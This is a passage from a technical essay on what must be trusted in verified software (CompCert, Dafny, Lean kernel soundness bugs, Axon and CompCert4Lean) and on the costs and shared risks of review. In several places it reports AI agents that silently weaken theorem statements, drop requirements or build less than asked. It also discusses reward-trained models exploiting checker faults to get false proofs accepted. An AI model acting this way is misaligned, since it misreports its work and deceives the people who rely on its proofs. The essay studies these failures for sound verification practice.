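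CompCert's proof stops at assembly text. AbsInt, which sells CompCert commercially, offers a tool called Valex that compares the finished binary with CompCert's output for some processors, so users can check each build as well as relying on the compiler's proof. The proof doesn't cover calls between code from CompCert and code from other compilers either. Those calls depend on both compilers using the same conventions for passing values, which CompCert's developers checked by reading the documentation rather than by proof.

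Despite these exceptions, CompCert has had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, and none of the bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé found were in its proved parts. This suggests that a reviewer with limited time should start with the unproved parts, and check the printer before the axioms.

### Why seL4's designers did not rely on CompCert

seL4 has a correctness proof for its C code, and CompCert has a correctness proof for compiling C. Putting the two together looks like the obvious way to get a proved binary. Gernot Heiser, who leads seL4's design, argues against it in a passage that Monniaux and Boulmé quote. The two projects use different logics, and nobody can be certain that they assume the same meaning for C.

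To see the gap, write $[\![S]\!]_1$ for the behaviours of the source under the definition of C in seL4's Isabelle proof, $[\![S]\!]_2$ for its behaviours under CompCert's definition, and $[\![C]\!]$ for the behaviours of the compiled code. If the source is safe under both definitions, the two proofs establish

$$[\![S]\!]_1 \subseteq Spec \qquad \text{and} \qquad [\![C]\!] \subseteq [\![S]\!]_2$$

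The desired conclusion, $[\![C]\!] \subseteq Spec$, requires a third statement, $[\![S]\!]_2 \subseteq [\![S]\!]_1$, which neither proof establishes. The C standard leaves many choices open, so two careful teams can formalise it differently without either making a mistake.

Heiser considers it safer to compile with gcc and then validate the result. If the validator uses the same definition of C as the Isabelle proof, it establishes $[\![C]\!] \subseteq [\![S]\!]_1$ without requiring the missing statement or any trust in gcc.

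The same problem can arise wherever one tool proves a program and another compiles it. It would affect a model-written program even if a person had read its contract carefully, because the contract has meaning only under one definition of the language.

Validating optimised machine code is difficult, as the validator Dynamo illustrates. *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local Memory for Translation Validation* (Rose and Bansal, 2024) presents Dynamo, which compares C procedures with 32-bit x86 assembly. It treats the compiler as a black box and tries to match the steps of the two programs, loop by loop. It also has to work out which movements of the stack pointer correspond to which local variables. It then translates the correctness of the assembly into formulas for an SMT solver.

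Dynamo handled C procedures of up to just over 100 lines and assembly of over 200 instructions, including code that the compiler had vectorised. It supports arrays whose size is known only when the program runs. CompCert can't compile these because it reserves all of a procedure's local memory at the start. Earlier validators for assembly, including the one Sewell and colleagues built for seL4, assumed that programs never use the address of a local variable.

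Dynamo removes the optimising compiler from the trusted computing base but leaves the SMT solver, the translation of C into a simple intermediate form, and the models of both languages. It also assumes that the program won't run out of stack space, and it doesn't support optimisations that cross procedure boundaries. A checker that runs on each output isn't always small enough for a person to review. Pnueli's separate checker was small enough, but Dynamo contains an SMT solver.

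### The same inventory for Dafny

Most of the model-written programs in earlier sections depend on a verifier such as Dafny. These are the parts of such a verifier and what a fault in each could do.

| Part | What a fault could do | What could take it out of the base |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and type checker | Verify and compile a different program from the one people read | A proved front end |
| Translation into Boogie | Lose or weaken an obligation, so a false contract passes | A proved generator of obligations, or a certificate for each run |
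| Boogie's generation of obligations | The same | The same |
| Z3 | Report "unsatisfiable" although a counterexample exists | A proof that a small kernel can check |
| Dafny's compiler | Run code that differs from the verified program | A verified compiler |
| C# compiler and runtime | The same | A verified compiler that goes down to machine code |

A fault in the first four parts can produce a false proof, while a fault in the last two leaves the proof valid but means it no longer applies to the running program. Tests can catch both, since either way the program does something its contract forbids, but a team that tests less because its code is verified will probably miss both.

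Dafny interprets each program twice, once to verify it and once to compile it. If the verifier and the compiler disagree about a language feature, the compiled program may not behave as verified. This is the same problem seL4 has, but within a single product. In a Lean talk from June 2026, the speakers describe Dafny's trusted computing base as "vast". They were presenting a competing tool, but the table supports their description.

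Nezamabadi and colleagues removed the double interpretation for their subset of Dafny. They wrote a single formal definition of what a Dafny program does, in the proof assistant HOL4, and proved both an obligation generator and a compiler correct against it. The generator's proof shows that if all the obligations hold, the program meets its contracts. The compiler translates Dafny into CakeML, whose own compiler has a machine-checked proof down to machine code. Because both proofs use the same definition, the missing inclusion from seL4 doesn't arise.

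The definition settles several details that a verifier and a compiler could otherwise treat differently. Dafny's reference manual allows the elements of a new array to have any values, but Nezamabadi and colleagues fill the array with a default value to keep the definition simple. Their definition evaluates expressions from left to right, while CakeML goes from right to left, so their compiler has to preserve Dafny's order. The compiler also turns each loop into a recursive function and each early `return` into an exception, and they had to prove each of these steps correct.

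They compiled and ran 18 programs, and proved the full chain for two small ones. One swaps two elements of an array, and the other is McCarthy's 91 function, a recursive function used as a basic test for verifiers. The subset covers integers, Booleans, strings, arrays, loops and method calls, but not the sequences that `Largest` uses, so `Largest` would first have to be rewritten with an array.

Dafny's parser and front end remain in the trusted computing base, because Nezamabadi and colleagues extended them to export the program to HOL4. CompCert's front-end bugs were also in trusted code. HOL4's kernel and the definition of Dafny must be trusted too. If that definition differs from the reader's understanding of Dafny, for example in how new arrays behave, the proof is still correct but applies to a slightly different language.

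The other way to shrink a verifier is to leave its front end unproved and have it justify each run, as Parthasarathy and colleagues do. Suppose $F$ translates a source program $S$ into an intermediate language such as Boogie. For each run, the front end also produces a proof, which a kernel checks, that

$$F(S) \text{ verifies} \implies S \text{ meets its contracts}$$

for this particular $S$. This is Rinard's credible compilation with a verifier's front end in place of a compiler. A dropped obligation would make the certificate fail, because $F(S)$ could then verify when $S$ was wrong. The certificate doesn't cover the later steps, so Boogie and the solver need evidence of their own.

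### A fault beneath a proved program

The Lean version of zlib has been tested in much the same way as Csmith tested CompCert. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which a Claude agent attacked the code, with the theorems and documentation removed so that the agent would not be told the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours and over 105 million runs in total.

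The agent found no memory errors in the Lean code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size field could make the runtime reserve far too little memory and then write past the end of it. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that date, so it also put programs unrelated to compression at risk.

The agent also found that a file with a declared size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The fault was in the library's own archive reader, and nobody had proved anything about that code. De Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* described the main theorem accurately, but "zlib verified in Lean" suggests that more was proved. The theorem covers data that the library itself has compressed, so it does not cover other files that an attacker might send.

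According to the Lean talk, the theorem now applies to data of any size up to a limit the caller chooses, instead of a fixed limit of one gibibyte. This change is in the theorem's statement, so a reader who watched only for changes in the proof would have missed it.

Projects can avoid part of the runtime risk. SampCert, a library that AWS uses for privacy-preserving data analysis, has proofs in Lean, but its deployed code comes from a custom extractor instead of Lean's compiler. The extractor therefore replaces the compiler in the trusted computing base.

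### How many kernels does a proof need?

On the proof side, a proof assistant has far fewer components to trust than Dafny, since everything depends on the kernel. De Moura wants independent versions of the kernel in other languages as a cross-check, and Lean has several. The official kernel is written in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself.

Much now depends on proof checkers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean that no person could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and declared full confidence in it. The article adds that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another.

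Several faults from the preceding months test that claim. They concern two further tools, Comparator and lean-inductive-models. Comparator runs an untrusted Lean file in isolation, exports the finished proof as plain data, and compares it with a trusted statement of the theorem. It protects against metaprograms, which are pieces of Lean code that run while Lean reads a file and can change how Lean treats it. The lean-inductive-models tool translates data type definitions into simpler ones that are easier to check.

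| Fixed in | Found by | Fault | Would another checker have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, July | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | The kernel didn't check some definitions for stray variables | Comparator blocks it |
| 4.32.2, July | Ramana Kumar | The kernel skipped type checks in some nested data types | nanoda rejects it, Comparator alone does not |
| 4.34.0, September | Daniel Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | Stored answers made the kernel's verdict depend on the order of its checks | nanoda and lean-inductive-models reject it |
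| 4.34.0, September | Selsam, as above | The kernel skipped a check when it couldn't work out a type | nanoda also accepted the false proof |
| 4.34.0, September | Selsam, as above | A counter in Lean's memory management overflowed | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were safe |

The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describe fixes for faults, each of which could lead to a proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows.

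In the best-known case, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, on 25 July. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it had no visible gaps. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, according to an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

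The disproof had also passed nanoda, which didn't have the bug, because Ramana Kumar's proof exploited a different bug in nanoda as well. Someone else had independently reported that second bug, and nanoda's developers had only just fixed it.

Checking a proof with two kernels gives much better protection against accidental errors. If each kernel wrongly accepts a faulty proof with a small probability $p$, and their faults are unrelated, both accept it with probability $p^2$. Someone deliberately looking for faults in the kernels, however, only has to find one more. The faults may also be related. The official kernel and nanoda both accepted one of Selsam's false proofs because of the same kind of mistake.

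Counting the kernels that accept a proof can also mislead if those kernels share code. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs Lean kernels on a shared set of tests, one experimental kernel rejected all 49 faulty proofs and accepted 100 of 102 good ones (see the site's *sonanoda* page). Its developers started from the code of another kernel, nanoda, so it probably shares many of nanoda's mistakes. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between kernels designed separately.

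Lean's kernel also depends on software beneath it. The counter fault had nothing to do with logic and could occur only on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The September release stopped accepting older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in them could make Lean unsound in rare cases. Auditing the few thousand lines of a kernel therefore doesn't cover all the software it depends on.

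*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz affair, questions how much Lean's kernel does and notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs. Lean's community is working on a proof that lean4lean is correct, which would be a more lasting remedy, and lean-inductive-models applies translation validation to the part of the kernel that failed in July. Ramana Kumar's company uses Candle, a proof checker he helped to verify.

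### Faults that nobody hits by accident

Monniaux and Boulmé had good reason not to worry much about the one critical bug found in Coq each year. To end up with a wrong proof about CompCert, a developer would have to trigger a kernel bug by mistake, in a way that looked innocent to anyone reading the source, and the resulting miscompilation would have to be rare enough to escape testing. They judged that combination highly unlikely, assuming that CompCert's designers weren't trying to bring it about. Coq's official list of critical bugs rates each one by whether somebody could exploit it by accident.

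Lean's developers reason the same way about the three September faults. All three require a deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check proofs from untrusted sources.

A language model that writes proofs is an untrusted source, even if nobody intends any harm. It may try thousands of approaches, and the system around it keeps whatever the checker accepts. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of producing a false proof that passes, the probability of at least one in $N$ attempts is

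$$1 - (1 - p)^N \approx 1 - e^{-pN}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability $p$ of the verifier accepting an invalid proof is one in a billion per attempt. A team that writes a thousand proofs then has a one in a million chance of getting at least one invalid proof accepted. Over a billion attempts, the chance rises to 63%. Training a model with a reward for every accepted proof increases the risk further, because the model will produce more of whatever earned the reward, including invalid proofs, and $p$ will no longer stay small.

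The second safeguard, that a person might notice something odd in the source, also weakens because people don't read generated proofs. Testing is the only safeguard that keeps most of its value. A false proof about a program matters because the program is wrong, and running the program may still reveal the error.

There is good evidence that models can find kernel faults when asked, since they helped find most of the faults in the table. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another bug, which made Lean 4.33.1 mark a very short false proof of that theorem as checked. There is much less evidence that models look for kernel faults unprompted in order to finish a task. The cases of cheating documented in earlier sections involved assumptions and weakened theorem statements, which are easier to exploit and detect than kernel faults.

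De Moura wrote in early 2026 that "a proof cannot be gamed". That holds for a valid proof, but a checker can accept a file that does not contain one, as happened several times that summer.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post from September 2026, sets out both sides of a \$256 bet between its authors, Max and Thomas, on whether an AI-written Lean proof will fool experts within a year. The proof would have to pass Comparator and withstand at least 48 hours of attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers. Either a subtly wrong theorem statement or a fault in Lean would count.

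Max expects it to happen. AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean, and models trained this way tend to cheat. He also points out that outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI found all of its reported bugs deliberately or came across some because a model in training had exploited them.

Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, expects more kernel bugs and more cheating but thinks people would catch it in time. An exported proof is plain data that can't run code, so experts can load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways. An exploit that gets past the kernel tends to fail some other test. For example, when someone writes the faulty data type from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

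That defence depends on somebody having a reason to look, as experts do when someone claims to have disproved the Collatz conjecture. Nobody looks at a proof that an ordinary generated function meets its contract, so for routine code the checks have to run automatically. Every proof has to be exported, checked in isolation with at least two separately written kernels, and checked again when a kernel is fixed. Dafny users can't do the equivalent because Z3 leaves them no proof to recheck, so they can only rerun the verifier after a fix.

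## What does each approach cost to build and keep up to date?

Machine-written proofs have become cheap. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), three agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 1,325 Lean proofs about Rust programs in about 35 hours. A typical proof took three minutes, and at list prices they cost \$1,792 in total, or about \$1.35 each. The other costs are building a translator or checker, running it, having people read what machines can't check, and repeating some of that work after each change.

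### Three optimisations, each built twice

In May 2026, Rinard published the first measurements of how much work it takes to prove a compiler optimisation correct compared with checking its output. They come from the experiment with the Axon compiler, in which Claude Opus 4.7 built each of three optimisations twice, once with a proof and once with a certificate for each run.

The first optimisation removes code that can never run. The second extends the first to remove "dead" assignments, whose values the program never uses. The third, constant propagation, replaces variables with known constants and does arithmetic in advance. Active time in the table is the time the agent spent working or interacting with Rinard.

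| Optimisation | Active time, certificate version | Active time, proved version | Ratio | Lines of proof added, proved version | Rinard's prompts, certificate / proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code | 18 min | 5 h 58 min | 19.9 | 4,348 | 1 / 21 |
| Unreachable code and dead assignments | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 11 min | 7.6 | 8,158 | 7 / 37 |
| Constant propagation | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min | 8.3 | 6,131 | 15 / 59 |

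The certificate versions needed no new proof because a proved certificate checker already existed. However, the agent spent another 3 hours 55 minutes and wrote 791 new lines of proof to make that checker faster and less strict, compared with 2 hours 33 minutes on all three certificate versions. With the checker updates included, the proved versions cost 3.5 to 4.3 times as much.

Rinard regards the updates as infrastructure that later optimisations can reuse, so the higher ratios are a better guide for a team that already has a mature checker. Neither set of ratios includes the work of building the first checker, which a team starting from scratch would also have to do.

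The agent repeatedly made the proved versions do less so they would be easier to prove. It first replaced unreachable instructions with "halt" instead of removing them, because removal would have changed jump targets. When its search for reachable code then became hard to prove, it instead added a check of the search's result on each run, and skipped the optimisation if the check failed.

The agent's first optimisation for dead assignments handled only three of the nine kinds of assignment. It also treated an assignment as dead only if nothing in the program read the variable, which misses most of the useful cases. Rinard had the agent remove these restrictions one by one, and each removal required more proof work. An optimisation that does too little is still correct, so no proof would have revealed the problem, and somebody had to notice that the agent had built less than Rinard asked for.

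The agent also chose slow algorithms that were easier to reason about. Its first proved version of constant propagation was too slow to use on the larger test programs. Replacing one algorithm in the dead-assignment analysis made that analysis 137 times faster on average, but required updating the proof.

#### The cost of each run

Writing and checking a certificate adds time to every compiler run. For these simple optimisations, checking the certificate took longer than optimising the code and writing the certificate combined. On a small test program, `k01_hydro`, constant propagation took 0.09 milliseconds, writing the certificate took 0.10 and checking it took 9.09. The proved version took 5.36 milliseconds in total.

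On the largest program, the proved version of constant propagation took 4.1 seconds, while the certificate version took 0.43 seconds including the check. The certificate version was faster on 11 of the 24 test programs. For unreachable code and dead assignments together, it was faster on only one program.

The agent spent 8 hours 30 minutes longer on the proved version of constant propagation, which saves about 3.9 milliseconds each time it compiles `k01_hydro`. At that rate, it would take about 7.8 million compilations to recover the extra development time.

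#### What the ratios apply to

Rinard's experiment involved one supervisor, one agent and three fairly simple optimisations in one compiler. The agent built each certificate version before the proved one, which may have made the proved version easier to build. Both methods use machine checks, and nobody read annotations or audited code under either, so the ratios don't measure how long a person needs to review a translator or a contract. They are relevant to a team deciding whether to prove an existing translator correct or check its output.

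Rinard expected the gap to be wider for harder optimisations such as lazy code motion, which moves calculations so that a program doesn't repeat them. Two months later, *Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, had written full proofs for lazy code motion and a more advanced form of dead-code removal. The proofs cover optimality as well as correctness. An agent can therefore write such proofs, though they may still take many times more work than a certificate.

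### Axon and its unaudited parts

Claude Code wrote all of Axon, the compiler used in the comparison, in 34 days under Rinard's supervision (Rinard, 2026, *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*). Axon compiles a small language inspired by Fortran to ARM64 assembly. Its 38,188 lines of Lean include 30,997 lines of theorems and their proofs.

Axon combines the two methods. The basic route from source program to assembly has a correctness proof, and the optimisations use certificates. If a certificate fails, the compiler continues without that optimisation, so the user gets slower but correct code. Rinard also has a proof of totality for the basic route, so every well-formed program compiles.

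The certificate checker has about 1,000 lines of code and over 4,500 lines of proof. All the optimisations together have only about 1,350 lines, half of which produce certificates. A proved checker four times the size of the code it checks makes sense only if that code changes often, as Axon's did. In 34 days, the nine optimisations went through 170 commits (recorded changes), 28 of them to register allocation. In one case, the agent suggested a new rule for choosing which variables to keep in registers and implemented it within minutes. The rule made some programs up to 1.85 times faster, and no proof had to change.

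Optimising is slow, however. The largest benchmark took 103 seconds to compile with optimisations and about one second without. Checking certificates took roughly 90% or more of the time spent on the simpler optimisations, but less than 2% of the time spent on register allocation, which is hard to do but comparatively easy to check.

The proved parts were slower to change. New features were usually added well before they were proved, so the compiler was unverified for most of its development. When a proof was difficult, the agent often weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions to its statement, or left out part of the proof and explained why this was acceptable. A search for Lean's `sorry` keyword finds the missing parts, but it doesn't detect a theorem that was weakened and then fully proved. Anyone using an agent this way therefore has to compare the final theorem with the intended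 one.

Rinard did not read the proved code or the optimisations. These parts of Axon have no proof:

| Trusted part | Approximate lines |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the source language | 200 |
| Meaning of the assembly language | 500 |
| Parser | 650 |
| Assembly printer | 580 |

They total about 1,930 lines, or 5% of the project. Rinard scanned them and thought they looked broadly plausible, but did not audit them rigorously. The 34 days therefore exclude most of the human review that a critical project would need. The printer deserves particular attention, as it does in CompCert.

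Axon's trusted definitions have at least one known mismatch with the processor. They describe a combined multiply-and-add instruction as rounding twice, but the processor rounds once. Testing also showed that the register allocator used a register that macOS reserves. A correctness proof could easily have missed this, because the assembly language definition describes the processor and not the operating system.

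### Is proving a compiler getting cheaper?

CertiRocq, formerly CertiCoq, is a verified compiler for the programming language inside Rocq. One of its steps gives a name to every intermediate result, so that `f(g(x))` becomes `let y = g(x) in f(y)`. The compiler's developers had proved a similar step correct by hand, which took several months and about 5,300 lines. One of them had also tried to prove the naming step correct and given up.

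*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to adapt the earlier proof. The model produced 7,783 lines in about 96 hours and was active for 62.6 of them. Paraskevopoulou sent 114 prompts, many of them just telling it to continue, and corrected two proof commands by hand. A few prompts contained mathematical ideas that the model needed. She did not record her own hours, and the months spent on the earlier proof included inventing the technique, so comparing those months with the model's 96 hours overstates the saving.

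The model also weakened a theorem without flagging the change, which Paraskevopoulou discovered only when she reached the top-level theorem. The original statement covered programs that run forever and required the compiled program to take at least as many steps as the source. When the model couldn't prove this, it deleted the requirement. The requirement was false, because applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source and two after compilation. The published proof therefore covered only programs that finish. Her blog post *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that models later extended the proof to programs that run forever, though "not without frustration and limitations".

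A much larger example followed in November. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), including Rinard, moved the proved core of a recent version of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many agents. CompCert's first version had taken about three person-years. The agents proved all 4,908 obligations on the project's list, and only three of the expert's 1,071 messages suggested a technical solution. Again the agents had a finished proof to follow, so this is evidence about adapting proofs, not inventing them.

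Agents used about 59% of the project's tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) to review and repair the translated definitions and theorem statements, and about 27% on the proofs that followed. The first review found 1,091 theorem statements that the translation had reduced to `True`, which anyone can prove. It also found that what looked like a build of the whole project hadn't compiled any of the translated files.

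The agents went through eleven broad rounds of review. The last problem with wide consequences turned up in the third, so Wang and colleagues think they could have stopped earlier, although they couldn't have known that at the time. The proof work exposed two more faulty definitions or statements. One was a theorem about floating-point numbers that had lost two assumptions, and the agents found a counterexample to it. Proof work never exposes a statement that has been reduced to `True`, so somebody has to look for it.

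Wang and colleagues also tested how easily a model could change the finished compiler. They gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active time to make compiled programs faster. Without further help, it added three new optimisations with proofs and produced 106 versions in which the compiler and all its proofs built successfully. In May, Rinard had found that broken proofs discouraged changes to proved optimisations, but this seems less of an obstacle for newer models. The tools also matter, since the same model produced 40 such builds on the original Rocq version and added no new proved optimisation. Wang and colleagues ran only one trial on each version, so luck may explain part of the difference.

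*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that compiles programs to machine code while they are running, so nobody could review its output by hand. Agents wrote the engine's 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean in four weeks, with 182 prompts from Ebner. The paper's theorem covers every program the engine might run, but it guarantees only that the engine won't crash, not that it computes the right answer.

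Ebner did not need to read most of the proof, but the trusted base includes a model of how Linux runs a program, and that model contained two mistakes. In the model, newly written machine code was immediately visible to the processor, and Linux placed all memory below a certain address. SafeJIT's code relied on both assumptions, so the proof succeeded. Ebner then asked an agent based on a different AI model to criticise the safety claim, and it found both mistakes within minutes. Once the agents had corrected the model of Linux, the proofs failed, and the failures showed which code had to change.

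Ebner's agents also designed the engine to limit the work each change requires. They made the C compiler separately process each function that generates machine code, so changing one function leaves the others' machine code, and therefore their proofs, unchanged. The proof still grew faster than the program, from about 45 lines of Lean per line of C in the first version to about 75 in the final one. Nobody reads those lines, so the growth takes computer time but little human time.

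### When does a reviewed translator pay for itself?

A proof costs about a dollar, far less than an hour of an engineer's time, so a simple comparison can count only the hours people spend reading.

Suppose reviewing a translator takes $R$ hours. People then spend $s$ hours on the source specification of each artefact, such as a Djinnlang specification. Without the translator, they would spend $a$ hours reading each model-written contract. For $N$ artefacts, the translator saves time if

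$$R + sN < aN$$

If $a > s$, this means that

$$N > \frac{R}{a - s}$$

Suppose that reviewing the translator takes 80 hours, reading a contract takes 2 hours and reading a source specification takes half an hour. The translator then saves 1.5 hours of reading per artefact. Since $80 / 1.5$ is about 53.3, it first saves time overall at the 54th artefact, when the total is 107 hours with the translator and 108 without it.

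A translator also needs another review when it changes. If it changes $k$ times and each review takes $r$ hours, the condition becomes

$$N > \frac{R + kr}{a - s}$$

Four further reviews of 20 hours each double the total to 160 hours and raise the break-even point to 107 artefacts. The assumptions are all illustrative, and the table shows how much the break-even point depends on them.

| Situation | Translator review | Time saved per artefact | First artefact at which the translator is cheaper |
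|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 80 h | 1.5 h | 54th |
| Four further reviews | 160 h | 1.5 h | 107th |
| Four further reviews, source already trusted ($s = 0$) | 160 h | 2 h | 81st |
| Four further reviews, source specification nearly as hard to read as the contract ($s = 1.75$) | 160 h | 0.25 h | 641st |
| Source specification at least as hard to read ($s \geq a$) | Any | None | Never |

The time saved per artefact matters most. The Djinnlang specification for `Largest` has five lines and the Dafny contract has three, so a translator may save no reading time on small functions. Translating an existing program, as rocq-dove does, saves the most time.

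A proof of the translator reduces $R$ only if the translator's specification is shorter or clearer than its code. The specification of `djinnc` is almost as long as its code, and a reviewer would have to read about 51 lines an hour to finish it in 80 hours. A proof helps more for Axon, because its unproved parts are only about 5% of the project. If a team has to build its own translator, $R$ also includes the hours spent building it.

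#### Translators that keep changing

The calculation so far assumes that the translator eventually stops changing. If it instead needs a review of $r$ hours after every $m$ artefacts, each artefact costs a further $r/m$ hours on average, and the condition becomes

$$N > \frac{R}{a - s - r/m}$$

With the same illustrative hours, a 20-hour review after every 40 artefacts raises the break-even point from 54 artefacts to 81. A review after every 20 raises it to 161. If the translator needs a review after every 13 artefacts, reviewing takes more time per artefact than the 1.5 hours saved, so the translator never breaks even.

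New translators can change this often. LemmaScript needed nine additions for its meeting scheduler and memory manager. If reviewing each addition took an hour, the two projects would have needed an average of 4.5 hours of translator review each, three times the saving in the example. Later projects should need fewer additions as the translator covers more of TypeScript, so a team might reasonably read contracts directly until the translator changes less often.

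Axon's design may reduce the work of making changes. None of the 170 commits to its optimisations required a person to read the new code, because the same proved checker checked the optimisations' output. Changes to the checker took more work, but the agent could repair the checker's proof and Lean could check the result. A reviewer has little to reread unless the top-level theorem or the definitions behind it change. A new language feature changes those definitions, so it still needs a review.

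#### Artefacts that need new proofs

Changing the translator can also affect finished work. Henniger and colleagues designed `djinnc` to leave an existing file of code and proofs alone unless someone forces it to write a new one, because the file takes a lot of work to reproduce. But `djinnc` compares obligations word for word, so a new version that words an obligation differently will reject every artefact containing the old wording until someone updates the artefact.

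Often the old proof will still work once an agent has copied in the new wording. At worst, the model has to start again. Redoing a hundred artefacts could cost from a few hundred dollars to more than \$20,000, based on the costs of Djinnlang's three benchmark programs. Teams can limit this by grouping translator changes into occasional releases, which also reduces the number of reviews.

Reading contracts directly also takes upkeep, because someone has to read the new contract when requirements change. With a translator, they read the new source specification instead. If every artefact in the example needs one full rereading during its life, the translator saves 3 hours per artefact instead of 1.5. The break-even point, including four further reviews of the translator, then falls from 107 artefacts back to 54. Rewriting only the code and proofs adds no reading under either approach, as long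 as the contract and its definitions stay locked.

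## How far does one mistake reach under each approach?

The hours spent on review don't measure the consequences of missing a mistake. Suppose a team has 1,000 verified artefacts, and each has a 1% chance of resting on an unnoticed wrong contract. On average 10 are faulty, whether one translator produced all the contracts or people read them one at a time, but the risks in the two cases are very different.

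If a fault in the translator would spoil every contract, there is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 is faulty and a 1% chance that all of them are. If people read the contracts and their errors are independent, the number of faulty contracts usually lies between 4 and 16. The chance that none is faulty is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

If each fault does separate damage, the expected loss is the same under both approaches. If a single fault is intolerable, as in a program where any hole lets an attacker in, reviewing the compiler once is far safer. Checking each artefact separately is safer when the artefacts back one another up. An electricity network, for example, might cope with ten faulty controllers but not with a thousand that fail together.

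A faulty contract doesn't always mean a faulty program, since the model may still have written the right code.

### Most faults are partly shared

Let $P$ be the chance that a shared fault exists and $f$ the fraction of artefacts it makes incorrect. The average error rate is $Pf$. The table shows different values of $f$ with $Pf$ fixed at 1%.

| Chance that a shared fault exists ($P$) | Share of artefacts it spoils ($f$) | Chance that none of the 1,000 is faulty | Typical number faulty if it exists |
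|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 99% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 100 |
| 50% | 2% | 50% | 20 |
| 100% | 1% | 0.004% | 10 |

The results in the last row are exactly what independent errors would produce, so a translator with one rare fault can be as risky as a thousand separate readings.

Many compiler faults appear only in rare cases. Solidity (2025), the project behind a language for blockchain programs, described a fault that affected arrays lying across the end of a program's storage. That layout is so unusual that the developers first classed the fault as undefined behaviour. In February 2026 they fixed a high-severity fault present in six releases, and found only three affected programs deployed across all compatible blockchains. Another fault, which Solidity announced in July, appears only when the compiler issues one particular warning. The code that issues the warning reverses the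 order of the program's inherited parts, and later stages can then compile the program wrongly.

Years of use had presumably removed the faults that affected common programs. A new translator has not had that use, so its first faults may affect many more programs.

Separate readings aren't independent either, because the same few people read the same model's work, and both the people and the model tend to repeat their mistakes. Most participants in Siu and colleagues' study approved specifications that allowed a losing plan, which is a shared cause as the table uses the term.

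In a classic 1986 test of whether separately written programs fail independently, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed an acceptance test then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

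One mistake accounted for much of the overlap. The specification referred to the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several coding tools.

Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote on each input, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group failed on 419.

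Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 contest problems to measure how much voting helps when programs share failures. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and only 27% when one model had written all three. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. No pair of models beat the best single model.

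Both experiments concern programs rather than contracts, and Nogueira and colleagues did not use the largest models. But contracts also have errors at boundary conditions, so a model that gets one such condition wrong will probably get it wrong in many contracts.

A second model is not an independent reviewer either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often.

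### Finding and repairing a shared fault

A fault that many artefacts share gives people more chances to notice it. Suppose a faulty contract has a 0.1% chance each month of causing a visible failure. If all 1,000 artefacts share the fault, the chance that someone sees it in the first month is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

With ten unrelated faults, the chance of seeing at least one that month is about 1%, and fixing it leaves the other nine in place.

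This advantage disappears when a shared fault affects few artefacts. Solidity's array fault had existed since version 0.1.0, and the developers fixed it only in version 0.8.32. That release introduced a new problem, so they advised users to skip it and go straight to 0.8.33, which still contained the high-severity fault that became known in February.

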